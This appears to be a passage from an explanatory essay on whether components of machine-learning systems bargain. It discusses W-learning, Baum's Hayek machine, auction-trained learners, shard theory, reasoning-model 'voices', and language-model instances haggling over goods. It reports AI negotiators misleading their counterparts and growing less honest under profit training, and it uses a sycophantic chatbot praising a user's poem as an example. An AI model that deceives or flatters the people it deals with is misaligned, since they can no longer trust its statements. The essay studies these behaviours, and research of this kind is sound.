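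The theory of pooled distributions can be useful even if it doesn't settle whether the parts are agents. If some real agents have utilities of the kind that Lee and colleagues assume, the theorems identify groups in which at least one member would be better off alone. The theory can also lead to predictions about a trained model. A researcher who suspected that a chatbot had a helpful component and a hostile one could estimate both from its responses, use the mathematics to predict how further training would change their weights, and then train the model to test the prediction. If it succeeded where predictions from other decompositions failed, the researcher would have a reason to prefer this decomposition to the countless others that fit the original output.

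## Systems whose parts do bargain

The parts of a machine learning system can bargain if they have certain properties. A routed expert lacks these properties, though engineers could in principle add them. Adding them one at a time shows which ones lead to exaggeration, threats and lasting deals.

### Turning an expert into a negotiator

Suppose two experts each add a number to the same position in the residual stream. The engineers first give each expert its own reward to learn from, in place of corrections from the shared loss. If both rewards are shares of the network's overall success, the experts are a team, like Groves's employees who share the profit. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2020) describes networks that learn similarly, with every unit receiving the same reward. This is impractical for deep networks because one reward carries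 so little information about which units helped, but no unit could gain by obstructing another.

Next, the engineers make the rewards conflict. Expert 1 now gets its highest reward when the two numbers add up to 10, and expert 2 when they add up to 4. Suppose each starts at 3.5, for a total of 7. Training raises expert 1's output and lowers expert 2's by the same amount, so the outputs move apart, to 20 and −13 and eventually to 100 and −93. The total stays at 7 because the changes cancel out, not because the experts have agreed to anything. If the engineers limited outputs to between −20 and 20, expert 1 would reach its limit first and the total would fall to 4, which gives expert 2 its highest reward. A penalty that rose steeply with the size of an output would stop the outputs from moving ever further apart, and a market would then be a reasonable model of the pair.

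The third addition is the power to withhold an output. Suppose that running lowers expert 1's reward by one unit but raises expert 2's by three. If expert 1 can stay out, it will learn to do so unless it gets something in return, and a transfer of between one and three units from expert 2 would leave both better off. Expert 1 now has leverage and a minimum it will accept. It still can't make threats, because a threat depends on what the other side does ("I'll stay out unless you give me two units"), and expert 1 has no information about that.

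So the engineers let each expert see the other's offers and respond before the layer runs. The two can then bargain over the range from 1 to 3, as in Rubinstein's model. Expert 1 might reject an offer of 1.5, or falsely claim that running costs it 2.5, and expert 2 might raise its offer. This works as long as expert 2 pays immediately.

If the experts can return favors only later, they need memory. Suppose they take turns, so that on each token one expert can give up 1 to bring the other 3. An expert with no memory would accept the help and give nothing back. If each expert remembers what the other did, it can stop helping when the other doesn't return the favor. The right model is then a repeated game, in which both do best by keeping the arrangement as long as a reward on the next token is worth at least a third as much as a reward now. Finally, the engineers could add a way to enforce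 promises. The experts could then make deals that they would otherwise break, such as a single exchange of favors with none to follow, and Nash's model would apply.

Bargaining depends on separate, conflicting rewards. If engineers gave memory and messages to experts that shared one loss, the experts might coordinate better, but they would still have nothing to bargain over.

### Control for whoever would lose most

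Researchers have built learning systems with some of these properties since at least the 1980s. Mark Humphrys designed one in which several learners share a robot body. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) describes them as selfish and in direct competition for control. Each has its own reward and learns its own Q-values (estimates of future reward), as Russell and Zimdars's subagents do. In each situation, every learner suggests the action with its highest Q-value and attaches a weight, and the robot carries out the action with the highest weight.

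The weight is an estimate of how much the learner would lose if the robot did something else. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two learners and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Learner 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the learner with the highest Q-value won, the robot would take action 1, and the learners would get 1.1 in total. Under W-learning, suppose instead that both weights start at zero and learner 1 is in control. Learner 2 gets nothing instead of 0.9, so its weight rises toward 0.9 and it takes over. Learner 1 now gets 1.0 instead of 1.1, so its weight rises only to about 0.1. Learner 2 stays in control, and the total is 1.9.

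The learner in control doesn't update its weight. It isn't losing anything, so an update would push its weight toward zero until another learner took over, and control would keep switching between learners.

Negotiated W-learning replaces this trial and error with a quick calculation. It requires the learners to have the same set of actions, so that each has a Q-value for any action another suggests. A randomly chosen learner starts in the lead with a weight of zero. Every other learner subtracts its Q-value for the leader's action from its Q-value for its favorite action. If the largest difference is greater than the leader's weight, that learner takes the lead with the difference as its weight, and the others compare again. In the example, if learner 1 starts, learner 2 takes the lead with a weight of 0.9. Learner 1's difference is then only 0.1, so the process ends.

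Humphrys tested these methods on a simulated house robot that had to vacuum, put out fires, follow strangers and keep out of the family's way. Negotiated W-learning scored 18.2 points per 100 steps, compared with 13.4 for ordinary W-learning and 6.3 for a single learner with one overall reward. With eight learners, the negotiated version took 2.3 rounds on average to choose an action.

These scores don't show that selfishness helped much. A different design scored 13.6 using a central switch, trained on the overall reward, to choose among five learners. So much of the improvement over the single learner probably came from dividing up a task with 1.2 million possible situations. Humphrys also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find reward sizes for the learners that gave a high overall score. That search largely determined how often each learner's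 preferred action would be taken.

W-learning meets the first bargaining condition, since each learner has a separate payoff that shapes the actions it suggests. The learners' interests conflict but often leave room for mutual gain. Each learner's weight also depends on what the others do, although no learner predicts how the others will respond. But a learner that loses can't block the action or withhold anything the others need, and the learners make no agreements. W-learning also isn't a real auction, because the winner pays nothing.

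A bargainer with a better fallback can hold out for more, but the fallback test gives the opposite result here. The closest thing a learner has to a fallback is what it gets when another learner is in control. If action 1 were worth 0.85 to learner 2 instead of nothing, learner 2 would lose control, because its weight would drop to 0.05, below learner 1's 0.1.

The negotiated version can even settle on a result that bargainers would all be willing to change. This table shows how much each of three learners would lose under each one's favorite action:

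| | Learner 1 in control | Learner 2 in control | Learner 3 in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to learner 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Loss to learner 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Loss to learner 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If learner 3 happens to start, learner 2 takes over with a weight of 9, which is what it would have lost by letting learner 3 act. Learner 1 would lose only 3 by letting learner 2 act, so learner 2 stays in control, even though learner 3 is no longer in the lead. Learner 1's favorite action would have caused no loss to any learner. If the learners could talk, learner 1 would only have to point this out.

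### An economy of programs

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, adds prices. Baum introduced it in the 1996 paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. The "idiots" are small computer programs that buy and sell the right to act on a problem.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. At every step, each program simulates what it would do and calculates a bid, which can't exceed the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and acts on the problem. It then collects any resulting reward, along with the winning bid in the next auction.

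Suppose a puzzle takes three moves and pays 100. Program A buys control for 60 and makes a good first move. Program B pays A 75 for control and makes the second. Program C pays B 90, finishes the puzzle and collects the 100. A and B each make a profit of 15 and C makes 10, so A earns money for a move that brought no immediate reward. If A had made the puzzle harder instead, and the next program had bid only 40 for control, A would have lost 20.

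Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) point out in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* that the parts of such a system are programs rather than utility maximizers. They don't plan how to make money. Successful programs create mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes those that lose too much money. Money is therefore a separate payoff for each program, as reproductive success is for genes.

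Baum and Durdanovic's economy learned to solve almost all of their block-stacking problems with target stacks 200 blocks high. The other learning methods they tried could handle at most eight. This success depended on the economy's rules. When bidders won at random, with higher bids more likely to win, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks. When the rules let programs create money, the programs exploited this instead of solving problems.

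An earlier design by the computer scientist John Holland had a similar weakness. Many of its rules were active at once and shared any reward, so a rule could profit just by being active at the right moment, even if it made the system worse. Baum and Durdanovic wanted programs to profit only by bringing in more reward from outside, so they gave every action an owner and made every payment by one program income for another.

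The owner of the problem has real leverage because it can refuse to sell. It refuses by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging owners a small rent at each step so that they don't keep refusing indefinitely.

The Hayek machine therefore meets the conditions of separate payoffs, conflict with room for gain, and leverage. Its programs respond to one another only loosely. Each program bids according to the state of the problem, and selection gradually favors bids that match what later programs will pay. The system enforces each payment, but a program can't make commitments about later steps.

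The Hayek machine is a market based on auctions. A buyer and a seller haggle when neither has a good alternative, as when one person owns a house and another owns its only key. In the Hayek machine, a program that bids low to keep a large profit is likely to lose to a similar program that bids a little more, so competition sets the price and leaves little to negotiate.

### Learners trained by auction

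Baum relied on evolution to produce sensible bids. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues instead train each bidder to increase its own profit. They prove that the bidders' best strategies can together produce the best behavior for the whole group. They contrast such bidders with the weights of an ordinary neural network, which have no problems of their own to solve.

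The system uses a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A learner therefore gains nothing by bidding more or less than control is worth to it. Suppose control is worth 0.8 to a learner and the highest rival bid is 0.6. Bidding 0.8 wins control for 0.6, a profit of 0.2. A bid of 0.7 would win at the same price, and a bid of 0.5 would lose the auction. If the rival bid were 0.9, the learner could win only by paying 0.9 for control worth 0.8.

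As in the Hayek machine, the winner acts and then sells the result to the next winner. Its profit is

immediate reward + γ × next highest bid − second-highest bid now

where γ is a discount for waiting.

This formula can give the seller more than the buyer pays. If the top two bids in an auction are 100 and 5, the seller receives 100 but the buyer pays only 5. Earlier learners may then be trained to bring about situations that attract inflated bids, whether or not those situations lead to any reward. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

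Their solution is to include at least two copies of every learner. The copies can do the same things, so control is worth the same to each. If they bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. Chang and colleagues prove that the group then has a Nash equilibrium in which every learner bids the true long-term value of its action to the group. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can gain by changing only its own bid. At this equilibrium, the highest bidder is always the learner with the best action.

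The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium, because other equilibria can exist. Suppose control is worth 1 to one learner and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, even though control is worth more to the second. To win, the second would have to bid over 100, and it would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Copying each learner makes this less likely because it gives each one a close competitor.

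In a task with six positions in a row and a reward only at the far end, groups without copies didn't learn the best route, while the best version with copies learned it efficiently. In another task, learners chose among ready-made skills for reaching goals in two rooms. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward from one goal to the other, the auction system adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

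Training does pursue a separate payoff for each of these learners, and they compete over something that can benefit them all. But the design removes much of what bargaining requires. If one learner refused to act, its copy could take over, so the refusal would have little effect. A learner in a Vickrey auction also doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, which Chang and colleagues present as a practical advantage. The system enforces payments, but the learners don't negotiate terms, and the auction works well partly because it leaves them so little to bargain over.

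*MoB* (Vyas, 2025) uses a Vickrey auction to choose among the experts in a mixture of experts. Each expert is a complete small network, and its bid for a batch of data combines its prediction error on the batch with an estimate of how much earlier learning the batch would put at risk. The lowest bidder wins and trains on the batch. On a handwritten-digit recognition task that introduced the digits two at a time, the system reached 89% accuracy, compared with 20% for a mixture of experts with a learned gating network and 46% for random assignment.

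Vyas proves that an expert in this auction does best by bidding its true cost. But a fixed formula calculates every bid, and the payments play no part in training the experts. Like the experts in a BASE layer, these experts gain nothing from the auction, so the theorem rules out an incentive to lie that they never had.

### Language models that haggle

The clearest examples of bargaining between AI systems involve separate instances of a language model, which are running copies that each have their own instructions and record of the conversation. Two instances can have identical weights but different aims, and if they can exchange messages, they have nearly everything the engineers had to add to the experts.

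Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had instances of Claude bargain over people's real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then had a separate instance trade for them in an online market, with a budget of $100. The employees couldn't intervene. The instances posted offers, made counteroffers and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterward, the employees met and exchanged the goods.

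In one negotiation, an instance suggested about $75 for a broken folding bike. The buyer's instance offered $55, and they settled on $65. Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, two of which gave some employees a weaker model. When the weaker model represented the same seller, the same bike went to the same buyer for $38. Across items that sold more than once, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.

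This market met all five conditions. The instances represented people with different interests, both sides could benefit from a sale, and either could turn down an offer. Each instance responded to what the other wrote. The agreements held because the employees honored them.

The instances were bargaining, even though some of their conversation was clearly imitation, as when one explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Bargaining requires that a party's aims affect what it does, and here they did. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had given their instances higher asking prices.

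*Project Deal* couldn't show how close the deals were to Nash's solution, because nobody knew exactly what each item was worth to each person. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) made this measurable by giving a buyer and a seller precise limits. For example, the buyer of a bag of rice could get it elsewhere for $2, and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1. Nash's solution is then a price of $1.50. If the buyer's outside price dropped to $1.60, the solution would drop to $1.30.

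In each of up to six rounds, both instances submitted a price and a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 320 negotiations with each of five models, using ten products and varying which side knew the other's limit.

The instances reached a deal at least 97% of the time. When both sides knew both limits, each model's average price differed from Nash's solution by at most 7% of the gap between the limits. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but this result is at least consistent with prices that vary with the fallbacks.

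When only one side knew both limits, that side usually got the worse deal. When the seller was informed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the buyer got 70% of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gave too much ground toward the other's opening price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that their instances worked out what the other side wanted but often failed to exploit this, and that the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. These instances bargained badly, but the five conditions don't require them to bargain well.

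They also tried to mislead each other. A language model with access to all the facts scored the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. The average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. The instances remembered nothing from earlier negotiations, so a seller that misled one buyer faced no consequences with the next.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model to increase its own profit, without directly rewarding dishonesty. A trained buyer moved the price in its favor by about 45% of the gap between the limits, or 45 cents on the bag of rice, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

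In one version of this training, the same weights played both the buyer and the seller, and were rewarded for the profit of whichever role they were playing. The model learned to push for lower prices as a buyer and higher prices as a seller, rather than to split the gains evenly. When two copies faced each other, they made fewer deals than before training, and their total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. Sharing weights didn't give the two roles a shared payoff, because the reward still depended on the role.

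The instances would be a team again if they shared the aim of maximizing their combined gain from the rice. Any price between $1 and $2 would then do equally well, and they would only need to find out whether the buyer valued the rice more than the seller did.

Each of these instances may itself be a mixture-of-experts model, but that doesn't make its experts negotiators. If two instances of Kimi K3 haggled over a bike, both would use the same experts in each layer. The same expert could help compute both the buyer's offer of $55 and the seller's refusal.

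## Whether learned goals would follow the boundaries of modules

A network could contain several goals even if none of its experts or heads has one, because training might build each goal from parts of many components. Shard theory, an account of how learning produces values, is an attempt to describe such goals. Its proponents sometimes describe the goals as bidding against one another and negotiating.

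### Learning to want juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain human values. They assume that the brain's detailed wiring starts out mostly random and that experience shapes it. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke.

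Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks juice. At first, the reward from sugar strengthens a simple reflex to reach for a juice pouch in plain view. Later, the baby learns to keep track of things she can't see. She happens to turn around, finds juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens both the turning and the reaching, so she becomes more likely to turn around when she knows juice is behind her. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, has a similar example in which crying brings a lollipop within reach. It calls the simple reflexes "subshards" and describes a typical shard as a chain of many of them.

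According to Pope and Turner, the resulting shard favors juice rather than the feeling of reward. Learning strengthens whatever thoughts came before the reward, and those thoughts were about juice. Suppose the baby grows up and someone offers to stimulate their reward circuit with a wire. The juice shard would make them less inclined to accept, since the plan would lead to less juice.

The theory also explains why people avoid temptation. If seeing candy activates a shard that favors eating it, other shards that influence planning may lead a person to avoid the candy aisle. Someone who simply weighed candy against health could walk down the aisle and decide there.

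### Bids without payments

When several shards are active, the brain has to settle on one plan. A baby might turn toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back to the juice. Pope and Turner expect learning to remove most of this dithering. They describe the process that combines the shards as a kind of bidding, in which an active juice shard makes plans that lead to juice more likely, perhaps by bringing a memory of juice to mind.

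One reader compared this to Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Different regions of its brain control behaviors such as tracking prey and fleeing. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the situation, and another region lets only the strongest signal reach the muscles. This process resembles Humphrys's W-learning more than the Hayek machine, because the winning region pays nothing.

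The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan summarized shard theory in nine theses in December 2022 and raised doubts about each. Chan pointed out that the theory doesn't specify what form the bids take or how the brain or network combines them. It also doesn't precisely define a shard or give a procedure for finding one in a network.

In a toy model by Chan, each shard has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into the probability of following each shard's advice. If two shards have equal scores, each has a probability of 50%. If rewards then raise one shard's score by 3 and leave the other unchanged, that shard's probability rises to 95% without any negotiation between the two.

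One of the nine theses is that the more goal-directed shards will take over. For example, a shard that favors health might keep someone away from a candy store. The shard that favors candy then stays inactive, so rewards no longer strengthen it, and it gradually loses influence.

Whether this is a real contest depends on why the health shard has that effect. If it steers the person away from the store only because staying away led to rewards in the past, the candy shard's decline is a side effect, much like the neglect of an expert in routing collapse. But a shard might also represent its own future influence and steer the person away to protect that influence. It would then have a separate payoff that shaped what it did.

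Some proponents expect shards to bargain. Pope describes someone who already values not stealing, among other things, and adopts classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being, to decide which charity to support. This new principle also has implications for stealing. Pope suggests that the old shards negotiate with the new one by looking for conflicts, then revising the new principle, limiting where it applies or rejecting it. But a single reasoner testing a principle against existing convictions would do the same things. Showing that this is a negotiation would require evidence that the convictions themselves respond to offers.

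Another proponent imagines an agent that values both dogs and diamonds. At work, its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs, so it ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than if it had concentrated. Both shards would gain from an arrangement that stopped the daydreaming, as John and David gain from their contract about pizza. But if daydreaming lowers the agent's reward, ordinary training could remove it without any agreement between shards.

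### A dispute about subagents

Despite this vocabulary, Pope and Turner wrote that shards are not full subagents, and they estimated that most shards optimize for things only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Chan explains that, by default, shards carry out strategies that past rewards have strengthened and don't plan or search for themselves.

A reader asked whether this applied even to a complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for making money in the stock market. One of the two authors guessed that even the most advanced shards wouldn't have private models of the world that they could consult separately. The author didn't want readers to imagine "a bunch of homunculi", or little people inside the head, but admitted knowing little about how advanced shards would behave.

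Another researcher replied that shards might have separate models of the world, because memories are stored in different places in the brain. For example, the memory that juice tasted sweet is a tiny model of what happens when one drinks juice, and it doesn't include when to say thank you. This is plausible, but to bargain, a shard needs information about what other shards will do, and a memory of that kind contains none.

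Richard Ngo thinks that shard theory doesn't address its most interesting question. He thinks its literal content is close to what many machine learning researchers already believe, which is that a network is a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He would prefer a theory of how simple heuristics combine into subagents that become more goal-directed at higher levels. For instance, someone's separate habits of caring about other people could develop into a utilitarian subagent that systematically pursues everyone's welfare.

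A second critic made a related complaint. The theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other, but it barely explains the steps between. In the critic's view, this leaves open how heuristics become an agent, only now the question applies to each shard. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, and later reported experimental evidence of several context-dependent shards in a network trained to solve mazes.

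Others doubt that shard theory adds much. Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety, compared it to a system like AlphaGo, in which one part of the network estimates how promising a position is, and questioned whether replacing that part with many shards would change any predictions. Another commenter doubted that sophisticated game theory happens between shards in the brain, or that coalitions of shards would preserve an AI's values. A single goal-directed shard might preserve them instead, or many shards might merge into one.

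Ngo is right that a range of cases lies between a reflex and an agent, and nothing in the design of a neural network rules out agents within it. But the evidence is weakest for the cases in the middle. Bargaining requires parts that respond to one another's likely choices, and Pope and Turner don't attribute this ability to most shards.

### One goal, many components

Suppose that training does produce goals of this kind. They would still not have to match a network's layers, heads or experts.

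Pope has suggested that one could view each layer of a network as an agent. A three-layer transformer trained by reinforcement learning can equally well be called one agent or three agents that pass messages, and the learning is identical either way. Pope then makes the extreme assumptions that one layer can only manipulate people, another can only solve math problems and the third can only help people, and that rewarding a task changes only the layer responsible for it. Each layer would then come to value its own task, and the network's behavior would be a compromise among the three.

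These layers would have separate payoffs only because of the assumption about training. In ordinary training, a reward for solving a math problem changes every layer that affected the answer. Pope acknowledges that real specialization is much less strict, and thinks of shards as concentrations within a continuous range of possible subagents.

The boundaries between experts can be equally arbitrary. A feed-forward network's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Suppose four neurons add 2, −1, 3 and 1 to a number in the residual stream, for a total of 5. An engineer could call the first two neurons expert A, which adds 1, and the other two expert B, which adds 4. If both experts always run, the total is still 5 and the network does exactly what it did before, so relabeling its neurons can't have given it a new goal or split an old one.

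In a real mixture of experts, the router skips most of the experts, but a goal could still involve many of those that run. Imagine a chatbot that has learned to seek its users' approval. A user shares a poem, calls it the best thing they have ever written, and asks for comments. The chatbot praises it. The reply might depend on these five components:

| Component | What it does for this reply | What it does elsewhere |
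|---|---|---|
| Expert in layer 6 | Marks the claim as the user's own opinion | Helps track who said what in news reports |
| Attention head in layer 12 | Copies that mark to the start of the reply | Copies names into greetings |
| First expert in layer 20 | Strengthens a signal for agreement | Processes polite requests |
| Second expert in layer 20 | Weakens a signal for criticism | Processes feedback on exams |
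| Expert in layer 30 | Makes words such as "wonderful" more likely | Does the same in birthday messages |

Removing any of these components might make the reply less flattering, but none of them seeks approval. The expert in layer 30 would promote "wonderful" just as strongly in a birthday message that no user will rate.

So far, this is only a habit. It would be better evidence of a goal if the chatbot also played down bugs in users' code, avoided giving them bad news, and changed its approach when flattery began to annoy them. Reviewing code would use many experts that praising a poem would not. Each routed expert runs on only a small share of tokens, so a goal that explains more varied behaviors is less likely to be contained in one expert.

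A goal could still have a compact part. For example, many components might respond to a single direction in the residual stream that represents the user's approval, and researchers might be able to strengthen or weaken the goal by changing the vector along that direction. But every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, so the direction wouldn't belong to any one expert.

A dense model could learn the same chain of steps, with groups of neurons in place of the experts. A mixture of experts trained only to recognize handwritten digits has clear modules but no apparent goals. The number of modules in a network is therefore little evidence of how many goals it has.

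Like shards, routed experts are active only in certain contexts. Learned goals might follow module boundaries if developers gave each expert its own reward, as with the two experts rewarded for different totals.

Shard theorists sometimes make the stronger claim that the values a system learns depend little on its architecture. They would expect a large transformer and a large network with a quite different design to develop similar values if trained on the same data in the same order. Chan is unsure about this, partly because small networks can learn the same task in different ways. In one experiment on a form of addition, a transformer with one layer relied on three to five wave frequencies, while a simpler network of about the same size used up to 50. Architecture can therefore affect how a network does a task, but a goal could still be spread over many modules.

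It is also unclear whether shards would form distinct parts of any kind. The researcher Beren Millidge interprets them as loosely coupled circuits, each producing a behavior that past rewards have strengthened. In this interpretation, the circuits most relevant to the situation become active and compete to determine the output. Millidge also describes an alternative in which a network is closer to one big circuit, and each reward slightly changes all of it.

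The evidence Millidge cites is mixed. In one image-recognition network, detectors for curves feed into detectors for fur, which feed into detectors for dogs, and each depends on many others. Researchers have found more independent circuits in transformers, but these are for narrow tasks such as working out which of two people received something. Millidge knew of almost no studies that had looked inside large networks trained by reinforcement learning, the kind shard theory is mostly about.

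### Voices in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers train them to do this well with reinforcement learning. Their written reasoning often reads like a conversation. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this is part of why the models perform well.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems in areas such as math, science and logic to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models. They used another language model to count conversational features in the reasoning, such as questions followed by answers and changes of viewpoint. With reasoning length held constant, questions with answers were 46 percentage points more common in QwQ-32B than in a chat model built from the same base. Changes of viewpoint were 38 points more common, and open conflicts between viewpoints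 were 29 points more common.

The language model that did the counting also divided the reasoning into voices and described their personalities. It found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One suggested new wording, and another objected that a suggestion added an idea that wasn't in the original. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, the same method assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the method can separate real speakers fairly well, but not that a model's reasoning contains distinct speakers.

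Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style affects accuracy, using a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" Strengthening it raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and steering the model in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model check its results and backtrack more often, which accounts for part of the improvement.

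The style can develop without any direct reward. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle, using the formula

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps, and the model's reasoning came to include more questions followed by answers. By step 120, the reasoning used the word "we" and seemed to contain two characters, one methodical and one more exploratory.

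Training on written dialogues first also helped. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, models trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for models trained on monologues about the same problems. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

These voices are better candidates for negotiators than routed experts. Each voice can respond to everything the others have said, and the text serves as a memory. A voice can object to a proposal and suggest another, but the reward formula gives the voices nothing to bargain over.

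Suppose the first voice proposes 30 + 4 − 3, and the second points out that this makes 31 and proposes the correct solution. The model gets a reward of 1 for the whole text. If it had stopped at the first proposal, it would have got 0.1 for the format alone. The training algorithm may give some words more credit than others, but all the credit comes from that one score. The score includes no penalty for the first voice losing the argument, so training pushes both voices toward the same goal of a correct solution.

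Changes of viewpoint became more common until about step 160, then less common as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. This supports the interpretation that the voices were a method of searching for answers. If training had rewarded each voice for appearing, the changes would probably have stayed common.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Knowing the answer wouldn't tell us whether the voices have separate payoffs, since simulated people can share a goal.

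A different reward could set the voices against each other. Developers could label two voices and reward the words of whichever one supplied the final answer. The second voice might then learn to reject the first voice's correct proposals and substitute its own, and the first might learn not to admit mistakes. The same weights would produce both voices, as in the training where one model learned to drive down prices as a buyer and raise them as a seller. If neither voice could submit an answer without the other's approval, they might also learn to trade approval on one problem for approval on the next.
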